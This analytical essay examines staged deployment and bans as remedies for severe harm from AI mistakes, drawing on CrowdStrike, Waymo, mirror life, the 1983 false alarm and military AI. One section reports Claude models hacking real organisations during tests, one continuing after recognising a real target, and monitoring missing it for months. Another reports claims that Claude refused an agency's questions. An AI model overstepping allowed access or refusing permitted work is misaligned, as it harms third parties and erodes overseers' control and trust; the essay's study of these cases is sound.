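CrowdStrike is a security company whose software monitors customers' computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024, it sent Windows computers a small file describing new kinds of suspicious activity, and the computers that loaded it crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

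CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs. Engineers had defined a new type of detection rule with 21 inputs, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. This did no harm at first, because the test rules and the four rules that CrowdStrike released in March and April accepted any value for the last input, so the software never tried to read it. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a particular value. The program that checked the rule before release passed it, because that program also expected 21 inputs. The software on customers' computers then tried to read an input that wasn't there, and Windows crashed.

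Testing, a clean record and an independent check had all failed to reveal the fault in CrowdStrike's file. A staged release almost certainly would have, because the file crashed computers soon after they loaded it. If CrowdStrike had first sent it to 1 per cent of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, and waited an hour, only about 85,000 would have crashed.

CrowdStrike already released its main software this way. New versions went to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It didn't stage the small files, which were meant to keep up with attackers' changing methods. The need to respond quickly to attackers had therefore left customers more exposed to an accident, even though nobody attacked CrowdStrike that day. The company has since begun releasing these files in stages, pausing at each stage to collect data,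 and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

Rolling back the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but it did not repair those that had already crashed. Microsoft had to publish instructions for fixing them by hand. CrowdStrike reports that about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

### How many miles prove that a car is safe

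Shah and colleagues use self-driving cars as their example of staging. Developers usually begin with simulations and closed tracks, then move to public roads with a safety driver behind the wheel, and later remove the driver and add new districts.

In 2016 the research organisation RAND worked out how much driving it would take to show that such a car is as safe as a person. RAND counted 32,719 deaths on American roads in 2013, when people drove nearly 3 trillion miles, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the number of miles without a death needed for 95 per cent confidence is

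3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred self-driving cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive enough miles to test their safety. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) therefore suggests that it may be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until a great many are on the road. By this reasoning, the later stages of deployment are part of the safety test.

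A developer can test a car's injury rate much sooner than its death rate. The human rate was 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so the same calculation requires only about 3.9 million miles without an injury. The developer can use minor collisions at first, and then injuries, to decide whether to expand deployment. This assumes that a system that causes few injuries will also cause few deaths, which is plausible for cars but would need checking for other systems.

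### Waymo's record

Waymo (2023) reported on its first million miles with no human driver, which included two collisions of the kind that people normally report to the police. By the end of March 2026 the total had passed 220 million, according to Waymo (2026), and by the end of June it was 271.3 million. Waymo compares its crash rates over those miles with those of human drivers in the same areas:

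| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The top row implies about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

Waymo takes the human figures from police records and estimates of traffic in the places where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. It also raises the human rate of injury crashes to allow for the 32 per cent thought to go unreported. If Waymo did this by dividing the police count by 0.68, undoing the adjustment would only reduce the difference in injury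 crashes from 82 to about 74 per cent.

The figure for serious injuries is based on so few crashes that missing cases could change it. When Waymo can't obtain a police report in time, it marks the crash as unknown in that category. Three additional serious-injury crashes would double Waymo's rate, though it would still be about 90 per cent below human drivers' rate.

The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and distracted people and those in old cars, so a sober, attentive person in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo also doesn't adjust for the time of day, and the cities it covers get hardly any snow. Its totals combine miles driven with many versions of its software, so a fault introduced last month would barely affect them. Waymo relies on a separate review of each new version before release to catch such faults.

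Waymo's total is now close to RAND's 275 million miles, but it doesn't establish how the cars' death rate compares with that of human drivers. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistical comparison of deaths and reports them together with serious injuries. RAND's figure also applies only if there are no deaths over that distance, and it is based on the death rate for all American roads rather than city streets.

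Outside assessments are mostly favourable, though few are fully independent. NetChoice, a technology trade association, cites an analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers. The analysis found that Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, which is close to Waymo's own figure. Hawkins (2026) reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete.

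Crash figures omit some failures. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, complained that Waymo's cars kept driving past stopped school buses, even after the company had changed its software. Passing a bus illegally doesn't count as a crash if the car hits nobody, and neither does stopping in the road and blocking traffic, as many of the cars did in San Francisco.

### Deaths and injuries along the way

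In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Testing was at an early stage, and the car had a safety driver who was supposed to take over if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside crosswalks. The safety driver was looking at her phone. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and a few months earlier it had reduced the crew from two people to one.

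The safeguard at this stage was a person monitoring a machine in which she rarely had to intervene. Uber had weakened that safeguard before it knew whether the software was good enough.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as its designers intended after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually safe, but the software did not recognise that she was under the car.

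California had allowed Cruise to expand its service less than two months before the accident. Afterward, the state's motor vehicle department suspended the company's driverless permits, in part because, it said, Cruise had misrepresented safety information. A regulator that decides when a company may expand needs accurate reports of what went wrong, but the company has a strong reason to make itself look good in them.

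RAND warned in 2016 that public anger over an early crash could stop the whole self-driving car industry, but it also said that releasing the cars sooner might save more lives overall because they would improve faster. Waymo similarly argues against waiting until the technology is perfect. This means accepting some harm along the way, which is reasonable for a technology that replaces human drivers, who already kill tens of thousands of people a year.

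### What carries over to general-purpose models

Waymo took about three and a half years to go from one million driverless miles to 271 million. Developers of general-purpose models often replace them within months. If a hospital gave an agent six months at each of four stages, it would need two years, and the developer might withdraw the model before the second stage was over. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability applies only to the exact configuration that produced it, so the hospital can't let the new model start at the stage the old one had reached. It can run both on the same requests for a while and use only the old model's answers. This is inexpensive and shows where the two differ, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the staff had acted on the new model's advice.

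The developer also doesn't choose most of the places where people use its model. If it releases a new version to 1 per cent of its customers, one of them may be a waterworks that a whole town depends on. The developer could forbid early customers to connect the model to dangerous equipment or, as CrowdStrike does, keep old versions available so that customers can wait. Beyond that, each customer has to introduce the new version in stages itself. Gao and colleagues' study of businesses that build on AI models suggests that many would not do this systematically.

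A staged release can also miss rare faults. Suppose a popular model handles a billion requests a day and makes a disastrous error in one request in a billion. If only 1 per cent of users have the new version, there is a 26 per cent chance that the error will appear within a month. After full release, it will appear about once a day.

Some failures can't happen on a small scale. The shortage of helpers that stranded Waymo's cars in San Francisco could not have affected a fleet of ten. To find such a problem early, the company has to simulate a full-sized fleet. Otherwise, it has to plan for the problem without having seen it.

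Monitoring is also harder with AI. A computer that crashes stops sending data to CrowdStrike, so the company can quickly see that something is wrong. A model that gives slightly worse medical advice produces no such signal, so a small release of it might look successful.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it in minutes, perhaps faster than any car company could recall a vehicle. But once the developer has published the model's files, anyone can keep a copy. Shah and colleagues describe such a release as irreversible. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo what it has already done. By the time someone stops an agent, it may have made a series of changes that need to be reversed.

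Staging by permission avoids some of these problems. A hospital could let an agent read records, then draft orders, then place orders that staff can cancel, and only much later place orders that take effect immediately. When the developer replaces the model, the hospital can move the new one back a stage. This takes work that the developer can't do for the hospital, but it limits the harm from each error, even one too rare to have appeared in any test.

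### Whether staging can prevent severe harm

Shah and colleagues seem inconsistent about staged deployment. For most risks, they recommend "observe and mitigate", which means releasing a technology in stages and fixing what goes wrong. They call this strategy insufficient for severe harm, yet they include careful staging among their measures for ruling out severe harm from mistakes.

The best reply is that a fault can appear before it can cause severe harm. If the grid agent doesn't receive maintenance records, it may burn out a line while it controls only a small town. Engineers can then connect it to the records before it controls the whole region, where the same fault could cause a regional blackout. Shah and colleagues also want developers to make the system robust before the first stage, so they don't rely on staging alone.

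This reply works when the fault appears while the stakes are low. At the waterworks, engineers could let the agent change the chlorine dose by no more than 5 per cent for its first six months. A faulty sensor would then cause only a slight overdose, and an inspector could trace the cause. But if technicians replace the sensor once every five years, the chance that they will do so during those six months is only about one in ten. The engineers could fit a faulty sensor on purpose, which is a standard test. But they would have to think of doing that, and they could equally well have thought of capping the valve.

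The stages also have to resemble each other. A regional grid has connections that a small town's lacks, so an agent could manage each town's grid on its own and still fail when it controls them all. Smaller steps reduce this risk but can't remove it, because the last step always brings in something new.

Some dangers have no small version to observe. Shah and colleagues mention that scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They had to rule this out by calculation, because a test could itself have caused the disaster.

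Self-driving cars are weak evidence for deploying AI in stages, even though their safety record is good. The worst harm one car can do is about the same in its first month on public roads as after millions of miles, and a test car killed Herzberg at an early stage. Later stages mainly add more cars. The record shows that staging can reduce harm that happens often enough to be counted. By DeepMind's definition, harm that happens regularly is never severe, so the record doesn't test whether staging prevents severe harm.

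The strategy also needs time. Shah and colleagues assume that AI will not make large sudden jumps in ability as developers gradually put more computing power and research into it. This makes it more likely that faults in one model will give warning of faults in the next. But they explicitly do not assume that progress will be slow in calendar time. If developers produce a much better model every few weeks, they can test each one against simulated storms, but hardly any will face a real one before being replaced, because next winter's storms won't come sooner when research speeds up.

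### Harm during testing

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of hacking ability. Developers run such tests in the earliest stage of deployment, before release, to decide what safeguards a model needs. A model is supposed to be unable to hurt anyone at that stage.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment, thought the environment had no connection to the internet. A misunderstanding between them had left a connection open. The models were told in their instructions that there was no connection and that everything was a simulation, so when they reached real systems, they at first thought these were part of the exercise.

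The three models responded differently to signs that they were not in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet and that its plan would then be unacceptable, but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic sees a hopeful trend towards better behaviour in newer models, but cautions that three isolated incidents can't establish one.

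Staging normally relies on the early stages being the safest. Here the models ran without some of the safeguards Anthropic puts on released models, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. The early stage was therefore safe only if the test environment was sealed, and nobody had properly checked that it was.

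Monitoring did not make up for this. The earliest of the three incidents was in April, but Anthropic found none of them until late July, after a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. Six runs were affected, so someone who read 1,000 of the records at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of coming across one. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its disclosure had not noticed anything either. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists further incidents within the next few weeks, during tests of models from Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

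Descriptions of the Anthropic incidents vary. Fortune (2026) wrote that the models "broke out" of the test environment, but Anthropic says they used a connection that was already open. The machine-written summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the incidents to a malfunction caused by misconfiguration. Anthropic calls them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software and instructions around the model), an explanation that also reflects better on its product.

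DeepMind's sense of "mistake" fits the research model best. Until that model realised that its target was real, it was acting on false information from its developer. The word fits Mythos 5 less well, because the correct explanation had appeared in the model's own reasoning. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real target, which DeepMind would normally count as misalignment. Anthropic attributes this to the model assuming that the real company was part of the exercise, but describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs.

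The clearest mistake was made by people at two companies, who each believed something false about the network. One of the companies then passed this on to the models as fact. Mowshowitz thought DeepMind's list left out a similar case, in which a person gives a mistaken order and the AI carries it out. Better models might notice the error more often. The research model did notice it, but only after breaking into a company's system. Checking every connection before the tests began would have protected all three organisations. Anthropic now plans to check its contractors more strictly and monitor test records continuously. It was also arranging for METR to examine all the transcripts, which could give a more independent account of what each model had recognised before it continued.

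## Situations where one mistake could cause severe harm

Shah and colleagues accept that a mistake could cause severe harm, and find this most plausible in two settings. An AI system doing scientific research might create a dangerous technology without realising it. Governments that fear falling behind a rival might also give AI a military role where the stakes are extreme.

One proposed way to rule out severe harm is to ban AI from settings where a handful of actions could cause such harm even without an adversary. Proponents think there are few of these settings, so society could simply keep AI out of them. A ban's big advantage over testing is that it works even if nobody knows how often the system fails. But somebody has to recognise each setting in advance, and everyone who might deploy AI there has to refrain from doing so.

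### Mirror life

The plan's example of dangerous research is mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, and evolution can't produce one because it would have to reverse every molecule at once.

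An AI system could suggest creating mirror bacteria for an innocent reason. Mirror-image drugs last longer in the body because the enzymes that break down ordinary molecules don't fit them. If a drug company asked an AI system for a way to make such drugs in bulk, a mirror bacterium would be a natural suggestion. The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes this kind of manufacturing as the main potential benefit of mirror bacteria.

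*Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, a December 2024 article by Adamala, Agashe and 36 other scientists, explains why a bacterium made of mirror-image molecules could be disastrous. Immune systems rely heavily on the shapes of molecules, and reversed molecules don't fit. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting that lets immune cells display pieces of an intruder, and they did not reliably trigger antibodies. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones. Mirror bacteria could still feed, because common species such as *E. coli* can grow on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images. Adamala and colleagues cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

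Most of the group initially doubted that mirror bacteria could pose major risks, and some had hoped to create them one day. The example suits DeepMind's purpose because if leading experts had worked towards the technology without seeing the danger, an AI system that learned biology from their papers could easily have missed it too.

The danger was discoverable, though. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, the scientists' case rests largely on existing experiments and established biology. A more capable system might have connected this evidence sooner, as DeepMind's premise about capability suggests. But it would also have needed a reason to investigate, and a system working on drug production has no particular reason to study the immune defences of plants.

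Some immunologists think the warning goes too far. One of them, Dr Perrin, told AAI (2025), the news service of the American Association of Immunologists, that it lacked a deeper discussion of how immune systems could respond and of the many drugs that might help. WHO replies that only a few existing antibiotics would work, because most are themselves handed. New antibiotics might protect people, but treating every threatened species would probably be impossible.

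### When the first failure is the disaster

A staged release limits harm because a small trial can do only a little damage. That isn't true of something that reproduces. Suppose mirror bacteria doubled once a day in soil, and a cautious laboratory kept 1,000 cells instead of a million. If they escaped, then after ten days there would be

1,000 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 1,000,000

of them. Making the trial a thousand times smaller would gain ten days.

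Staging also relies on being able to withdraw whatever went wrong. Adamala and colleagues considered mirror antibiotics, resistant crops and specially made viruses, and concluded that nobody could spread them widely enough to stop mirror bacteria in the wild. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Homeland Security News Wire's summary of a RAND strategy, warns that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. It adds that rules that adapt as evidence arrives are unlikely to help much, because there are few reliable early signs.

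Researchers can still learn a good deal without making a mirror organism. Adamala and colleagues suggest studying how immune systems react to mirror molecules, which can't reproduce. As with the Manhattan Project's calculation about igniting the atmosphere, researchers can answer the question without risking the disaster. But people do such work only when they already suspect a danger.

### Whether biosafety review would catch it

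A defender of DeepMind can reply that when an AI system proposes an organism, a laboratory still has to get the work approved, pay for it and order the materials before the organism exists. WHO already offers governments and institutions a framework for deciding whether proposed research is acceptable, which covers laboratory safety, security and research that could be misused. Biologists also handle lethal germs in sealed laboratories, and they can engineer a bacterium to depend on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature.

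Adamala and colleagues think none of this would be enough for mirror bacteria. Evolution or human error could defeat an engineered dependence, and accidents happen with some regularity even in high-containment laboratories. Suppose 20 laboratories kept mirror bacteria for 30 years, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of an escape in any year. The chance of at least one escape would be

1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

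or nearly one in two. For ordinary germs that might be tolerable, because people can often recover. In 1978, smallpox from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, infected a photographer who worked in the same building. She died, but health officials vaccinated hundreds of people who might have caught it, and the outbreak ended. They already had a vaccine, and smallpox infects only humans.

Review is weak in a different way, because reviewers look for dangers they know about. Before 2024, a committee considering mirror bacteria would probably have consulted people much like Adamala's co-authors, most of whom did not yet see a serious risk. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, adds that mirror life falls outside the assumptions behind modern biosafety.

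Even so, people found this danger in time. WHO repeats the 2024 estimate that mirror life is at least a decade away, and Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, puts it at 10 to 30 years. An article in Think Global Health reported no known scientist who still had the long-term goal of creating it. However, restraint has been mostly voluntary. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, while Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research with potential for misuse. The work that leads towards mirror life also has legitimate uses, and it continues. BBC Science Focus reports that the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing.

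Mirror life is so hard to build that researchers had plenty of time to reconsider it. They would not have that time with a dangerous compound that a laboratory could make in a week. The delay between an AI system's suggestion and the finished product is therefore a safeguard, and automated laboratories would shorten it.

The proposed ban would also work poorly for research, because society may not know in advance which work will lead to a dangerous discovery. Scientists now know the danger of mirror bacteria, so society can forbid anyone, human or AI, to create them. But banning AI from all of chemistry and biology to prevent the next such discovery would give up many of the benefits DeepMind hopes for. A more workable rule would single out features that make any error hard to reverse. For example, a laboratory could require outside review whenever an AI system proposes making something new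 that can copy itself.

### The false alarm of 1983

Military planners know that nuclear weapons carry extreme stakes, but they have still had trouble with machines that make mistakes. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

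Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether a satellite warning of five American missiles was real. The system rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov reported a malfunction because he thought an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and he knew that the system was new. Ground radar did not confirm the launches. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

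The false warning closely resembles a mistake in DeepMind's terms, because the system lacked information about what it was detecting and nobody wanted it to raise a false alarm. Petrov's data about the clouds was no better than the system's, but he had a general understanding of how nuclear wars might start, which its designers had not built into it.

His doubts also made sense statistically. Suppose a real surprise attack had a one in 100,000 chance of happening on any given day, and the system raised a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Even if it never missed an attack, the chance that a particular alarm was real would be about

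0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.01

or 1 per cent. A good operator would want other evidence before believing it.

Petrov's story supports having a person check a machine's output before it can lead to disaster, but it doesn't show that the person will usually catch an error. Petrov later put the odds of a real attack at about even. He had a civilian engineering education, and he believed that colleagues with purely military training would have reported the warning as genuine. People also tend to accept a machine's advice, as the radiologists did when an AI system's suggestions were wrong. No one can know what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack, because his superiors would still have had to decide whether to respond, and they might have waited for radar confirmation.

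### Human control over nuclear weapons

Shah and colleagues' example of a ban also concerns nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later, the US Congress wrote into its annual defence law the related principle that AI should not weaken the requirement that people take deliberate action to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

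The Lima statement has no inspections to enforce it, and Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, did not join it. A government can evidently favour human control while opposing international rules about it. When the UN General Assembly passed a resolution in December 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, the United States and Russia both voted against it.

The statement also doesn't cover warning systems. A president could keep sole control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and still rely on AI to judge whether an attack is under way. In 1983, people controlled the decision at every level, but the warning was wrong. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a leader has only minutes to decide and little chance to check what an AI system reports. Keeping AI mistakes out of nuclear decisions would also require limits on AI in warning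 systems, or at least a separate source of evidence like the Soviet ground radar.

### The dispute over autonomous weapons

The other military test of a ban began with Anthropic, an AI developer that would not let the US Defense Department use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons. These weapons select and attack targets with no person involved. The Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had said it would contract only with AI companies that allowed "any lawful use". Anthropic's head explained the refusal on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

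Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thought today's most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for them and would put American troops and civilians at risk. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. Anthropic had offered to work with the Department to make the systems more reliable, but he said the Department had not accepted. He also refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, but on civil liberties grounds.

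Amodei gave no error rates, so his statement doesn't show how Claude would compare with soldiers, who also make targeting mistakes. The agent tests described earlier are consistent with his view, but they did not involve combat.

The Department held that a private company should not be able to limit lawful military action. The law leaves considerable room for autonomy. A 2023 Defense Department directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also calls for testing and senior review, so from the Department's point of view, the military already had its own safeguards against mistakes. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Department's under secretary for research and engineering, accused Amodei of wanting to personally control the military.

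In March the Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The label blocked the company from certain military contracts, and the government had never publicly applied it to an American firm. Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C.

The Department also made an argument about reliability in court. Its evidence, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), was that Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had claimed an operation under consideration would break its terms of use. The Department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Anthropic worried that Claude would attack when it shouldn't, which could also kill people. Training a model to refuse more often reduces the risk Anthropic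 worried about but may increase the one the Department feared.

The courts reached different results. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, called one designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had punished a critic, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. It had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but ruled that the law in that case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, and that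 Anthropic had later resolved the refusals. The court still upheld the designation because Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. These rulings concerned retaliation and the government's buying powers and did not settle whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case.

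The two sides still describe the disagreement differently. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development (remarks reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Amodei's February statement listed only mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and noted that the Department was already using Claude to plan operations. According to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, the military kept using Claude to support the bombing campaign in Iran after the dispute became public.

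Mistakes by autonomous weapons would not necessarily cause severe harm in DeepMind's sense. A weapon that identified its targets correctly 99 per cent of the time would hit the wrong target about 100 times in 10,000 strikes. That would be terrible, but wars already cause harm on that scale. The greater danger is escalation, for example if the weapon attacked the forces of another nuclear power. The dispute is therefore better evidence about whether a ban can hold than about how likely severe harm is.

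### Who decides, and whether rivals hold back

Shah and colleagues do not say who should decide that a setting is too dangerous for AI. The developer knows its model best but usually doesn't see how customers will use it, while the customer understands the setting but wants the work done. Anthropic, as the developer, tried to set the limit, and the Department removed the company from the supply chain. Amodei had promised to help the Department move to another provider if it dropped Claude, so Anthropic's refusal could keep its own models out of autonomous weapons while another provider's models were used instead.

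A government could set limits that bind every developer, but in military matters it is also the customer, and it has rivals. Suppose two countries each consider letting AI launch a counterattack without waiting for a person. Both might be safer if neither did. But if one country automates, the other may fear losing its weapons before its leaders can react, and automate as well. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the US Department of War took a similar view of competition in general, telling the military to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfectly aligned AI. Shah and colleagues treat military use as an exception because of competitive pressure, but that pressure also makes their remedy hard to apply.

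Restraint is easier when it means giving up little. Leaders already want to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves, so Biden and Xi gave up little in the Lima statement. Mirror bacteria offer few benefits that scientists can't get in other ways, and an escape would threaten whoever made them. Even so, RAND warns in its strategy that someone might make them because they don't believe the warnings or expect to control the bacteria as a weapon. It recommends working openly with China and other scientific powers, because a ban that only allies observe could provoke the competition it is meant to prevent. Restraint is harder with autonomous weapons because they may help win battles.

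### Many small deployments

A ban on AI in extreme-stakes settings would also miss danger that builds up from individually harmless systems. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused a series of brief voltage dips. About 60 data centres switched to backup power, as their protective equipment required, and the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand almost at once. In a January 2025 review, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, found that voltage and frequency had risen, though not to dangerous levels. It warned that larger such losses could cause serious problems.

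AI did not cause this event, and each data centre had a sensible reason to protect its equipment. But AI agents could create the same problem. For example, a grid might be able to handle a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts of supply and have 200 agents that each control 30 megawatts. No single agent comes close to endangering the grid, so a regulator who assessed them one at a time would approve them all. If the agents share an error and shut down in the same heatwave, the grid loses 6,000 megawatts, twice the loss it can handle.

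Regulators could instead limit the total megawatts controlled by agents built on any one model. On this grid, a limit of 3,000 megawatts would keep a model's worst shared failure within the reserve. Regulators would have to know which model each operator uses, and the limit would not help if agents built on different models made the same error.

In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in other countries published principles for using AI in the control systems of utilities and industrial plants. The agencies advise operators not to rely on language models for safety decisions, to keep people in charge, and to have a safe fallback. This advice is close to the ban that DeepMind proposes, but operators are not required to follow it.

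Financial regulators are more used to looking at whole systems. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, warned that AI could lead firms to take similar positions and react in the same way under stress, making a shock worse. It also considered trading systems that learn to profit from crises and might help cause them. DeepMind would class that second danger as misalignment, but if several systems misjudged a bond's value in the same way, that could be a mistake. Banks already hold capital against losses and exchanges can halt trading, which gives some protection even if nobody finds the faulty model.

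Healthcare differs because the harm would usually accumulate slowly. If a model gave slightly wrong advice that raised the risk of death by one in 10,000, and 50 million patients followed it, about 5,000 more would die. These deaths could be spread over years and thousands of hospitals, so doctors might not connect them. Harm this slow and regular would probably fall outside what DeepMind means by a severe mistake.

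### Exceptions or counterexamples

None of these cases refutes DeepMind's claim that severe harm from mistakes is significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. Shah and colleagues themselves named research and military use, and a few examples of possible disasters are little evidence of how probable they are. The same technology could also make both accidents and deliberate harm possible. Adamala and colleagues point out that once someone had built a contained mirror bacterium, others could fairly easily remove its safeguards. A critic would have to show that accidents were at least a comparable part of the danger.

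The cases count more heavily against the claim that the remedies already exist. People can't ban a discovery they don't recognise as dangerous, and testing it might itself cause the disaster. In military use the danger is easy to recognise, but those who would have to observe a ban are under pressure to break it. DeepMind could answer that both problems need work on biosecurity and arms control rather than on AI models. That would be a good reason for an AI laboratory to leave them out of a technical plan, but DeepMind doesn't give that reason.

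DeepMind already allows an exception for settings with extreme stakes, but combined deployments are harder to fit into it. Its argument assumes that such settings are rare and that people can identify them. On the imaginary grid, the stakes become extreme when the 101st agent starts work, because the agents then control 3,030 megawatts between them. That agent is no different from the first hundred, and its operator may not know that the others exist.
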